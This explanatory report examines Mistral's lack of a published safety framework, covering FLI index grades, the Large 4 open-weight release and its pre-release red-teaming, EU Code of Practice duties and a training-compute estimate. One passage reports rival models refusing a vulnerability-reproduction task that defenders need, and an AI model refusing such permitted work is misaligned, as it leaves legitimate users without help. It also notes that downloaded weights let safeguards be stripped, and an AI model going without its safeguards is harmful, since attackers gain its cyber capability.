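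The latest direct evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June. In its grading sheets, Mistral's entry reads "No Public Safety Framework", and a separate table on the Seoul commitments records that Mistral signed them but that its framework "is not published". Of the seven graded companies that signed, only Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had no framework. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in all, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Mistral came last with an average of 0.33, receiving an F in five of the six areas and a D- for sharing information, though the average also covers many things besides frameworks, including benchmark results and whistleblower protection.

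The institute had so little to grade that it filled parts of Mistral's entry with the text of the Seoul commitments, which it marked "just for reference". It wrote "Not applicable" for how Mistral looks for unknown risks and for how Mistral models the ways harm could happen. It urged Mistral to publish a full framework and explain who inside the company is responsible for safety.

The institute took its criteria for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, although the institute's own reviewers decided the grades. Mistral's F in the index is therefore not fully independent confirmation of SaferAI's "very weak" rating. This overlap matters much less for whether a framework exists, which doesn't depend on anyone's criteria. Mistral also had chances to correct a mistake, but it didn't answer the institute's survey and, as far as AFP reported its later reply, didn't say that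 the institute had overlooked a document. METR and the institute both contradict some aggregator websites that say Mistral has published a framework.

The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Mistral's defenders could argue from this that a framework may not be worth much if a company can rewrite it when a promise becomes inconvenient. But, as with xAI's missing model card, the reviewers could object because the promises were in writing. Anyone can compare the nine versions of Anthropic's policy that METR lists since September 2023 and see what Anthropic dropped, which nobody can do for Mistral.

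### Mistral Large 4

Mistral had a good occasion to publish a framework in October 2026, when it released Large 4, its largest and most capable model. It opened a public preview on 6 October and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Mistral said that until then it would red-team the model with cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities, using a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

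This was a sensible way to prepare an open-weight release, because people who download the weights can remove the safeguards. Mistral deserves credit for doing some of what a safety framework would require.

But it announced the release date before testing was over, and it does not appear to have said what result would have made it withhold the weights. A framework would have set that threshold in advance. Mistral also changed the model during those weeks by giving it three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a command line, rose from 28% to 41%. It isn't clear whether the state authorities tested the improved version or only the earlier one.

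Whether Mistral has published a safety framework matters most for cyberattacks. One test uses real flaws in open-source programs, which a model has to reproduce and then fix. Mistral said that Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral reasonably argues that defenders often have to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, and that a model that refuses is no use to them. But Mistral was about to give the same capability to everyone, including attackers, who also need to reproduce vulnerabilities.

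Mistral released the model's weights on 29 October, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). Mistral said in its announcement that the finished model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. This suggests that Mistral put real work into the model's safeguards, but the figure doesn't cover copies retrained to stop refusing.

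Mistral's best defence of the release may be that attackers already had alternatives. Large 4 scored 51% on a broader index of cyber skills from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56% and a recent DeepSeek model at 57%. Mistral could have set out this comparison in a safety framework, but it would also have had to state what it would do when its own model was the most capable one available.

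Large 4 also makes it harder to argue that Mistral has no "frontier" models and so isn't obliged to have a framework for severe risks. Mistral advertises the model as having the best score in the world on a test of hacking skill. Large 4 still trails the leaders in some areas, though. In blind comparisons of coding answers, human graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 78% of the time.

### The EU Code of Practice

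Mistral has also signed the EU's Code of Practice, which overlaps with the Seoul promise. Developers of general-purpose models can use this voluntary code, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, the AI Act's class of most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A company whose model passes that threshold must notify the European Commission, though it may argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. Publishing a model's weights does not exempt it.

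For a model in this class, the company must write a safety and security framework. It must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Manipulation is close to the danger that Mensch considers most pressing. The company must set measurable thresholds for the risk it will accept, justify them, and leave a margin for error in case its safeguards fail. Before it releases a model, it must also report the risks it found and what it did about them. The report also sets out how the company intends the model to behave and which topics the model should refuse to discuss.

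A framework like this would contain most of what Mistral promised in Seoul, and the Code is stricter about thresholds. The Code and the Seoul commitments differ on publication. Under the Code, the company sends its full framework and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It has to publish only summaries, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can remove material that would weaken its security or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't need to publish a summary of its framework if all its models are at least about as safe as a reference model whose risks it has already found acceptable.

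So Mistral could have given the AI Office a complete framework, be following the Code in full, and still be breaking its Seoul promise to publish one. Giving the AI Office a complete framework might be better for safety than publishing a thin one, because the Office can ask questions and demand changes. But a researcher, or a company deciding whether to install Large 4, could not read it.

Developers can publish the documents they write for regulators, as Anthropic has done. In addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy, it has a public Frontier Compliance Framework, which uses legal definitions of severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Unlike the EU, California requires large developers to publish a framework on their websites. That law is unlikely to apply to Mistral, because it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations,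 ten times the EU's threshold.

### Whether Large 4 is a model with systemic risk

The safety chapter binds Mistral only if at least one of its models belongs to the systemic-risk class, and Large 4 is the obvious candidate. A common approximation for the number of operations in training is:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token, so only these active parameters enter the calculation.

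Each training token therefore takes about 6 × 49 billion = 294 billion operations. If Mistral trained Large 4 on more than roughly 34 trillion tokens, the model passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2024. Training Mistral's Large 4 on the same amount would have taken about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. Alibaba used about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 in 2025, an amount that would put Large 4 just over the threshold.

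Mistral does not appear to have disclosed its own figure, which fits its general policy of not communicating about its training data. But it has disclosed its hardware, which allows a second rough estimate. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Each can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, though developers never get the full speed in practice. At 40% of that speed, the cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about 30 days, and at 20% in about two months. Training runs for large models often last that long.

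The threshold applies to all of a model's training, including reinforcement learning, so Large 4 could have crossed it with fewer than 34 trillion tokens of initial training. It could well have done so, but nobody outside Mistral can confirm that without knowing the number of tokens or the length of the run.

Mistral does not appear to have said publicly whether it treats Large 4 as a model with systemic risk. If it does, the Code requires it to have a framework, though perhaps not a public one. If it doesn't, either the model is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or Mistral has an argument that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding it. The threshold is clear enough for Mistral to say whether Large 4 exceeds it, although the company has asked the EU for clearer thresholds.

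### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, eleven days after releasing the weights of Large 4, Mistral signed another voluntary commitment, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, an initiative of French president Emmanuel Macron. The leaders of six countries, including France, Canada and the Netherlands, signed it. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), so did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere. Google, Meta and xAI were not on the initial list, which remains open to new signatories. SaferAI, which had called Mistral's risk management "very weak", also signed.

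The official text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation. It also refers to the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. Mistral could easily have produced such a result by publishing the framework it promised in 2024.

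In the first of the Call's three main commitments, policymakers, researchers and developers agree to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They are to build it on existing frameworks and support it with shared technical standards and tests. This could eventually spare Mistral from having to invent its own thresholds and methods. It could also make companies easier to compare, since each now decides for itself what counts as a severe risk.

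Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call is too weak. The wording of the first commitment partly supports this criticism. The signatories are to build a common framework, so Mistral could take part for years without publishing its own. In Seoul, by contrast, each company made its own promise with a deadline, and Mistral still missed it.

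The companies also promised mechanisms for shutting models down, according to Stanciuc. Mistral can switch off Large 4 on its own servers, but the weights were already public when it signed, so it cannot shut down the copies that others have downloaded.
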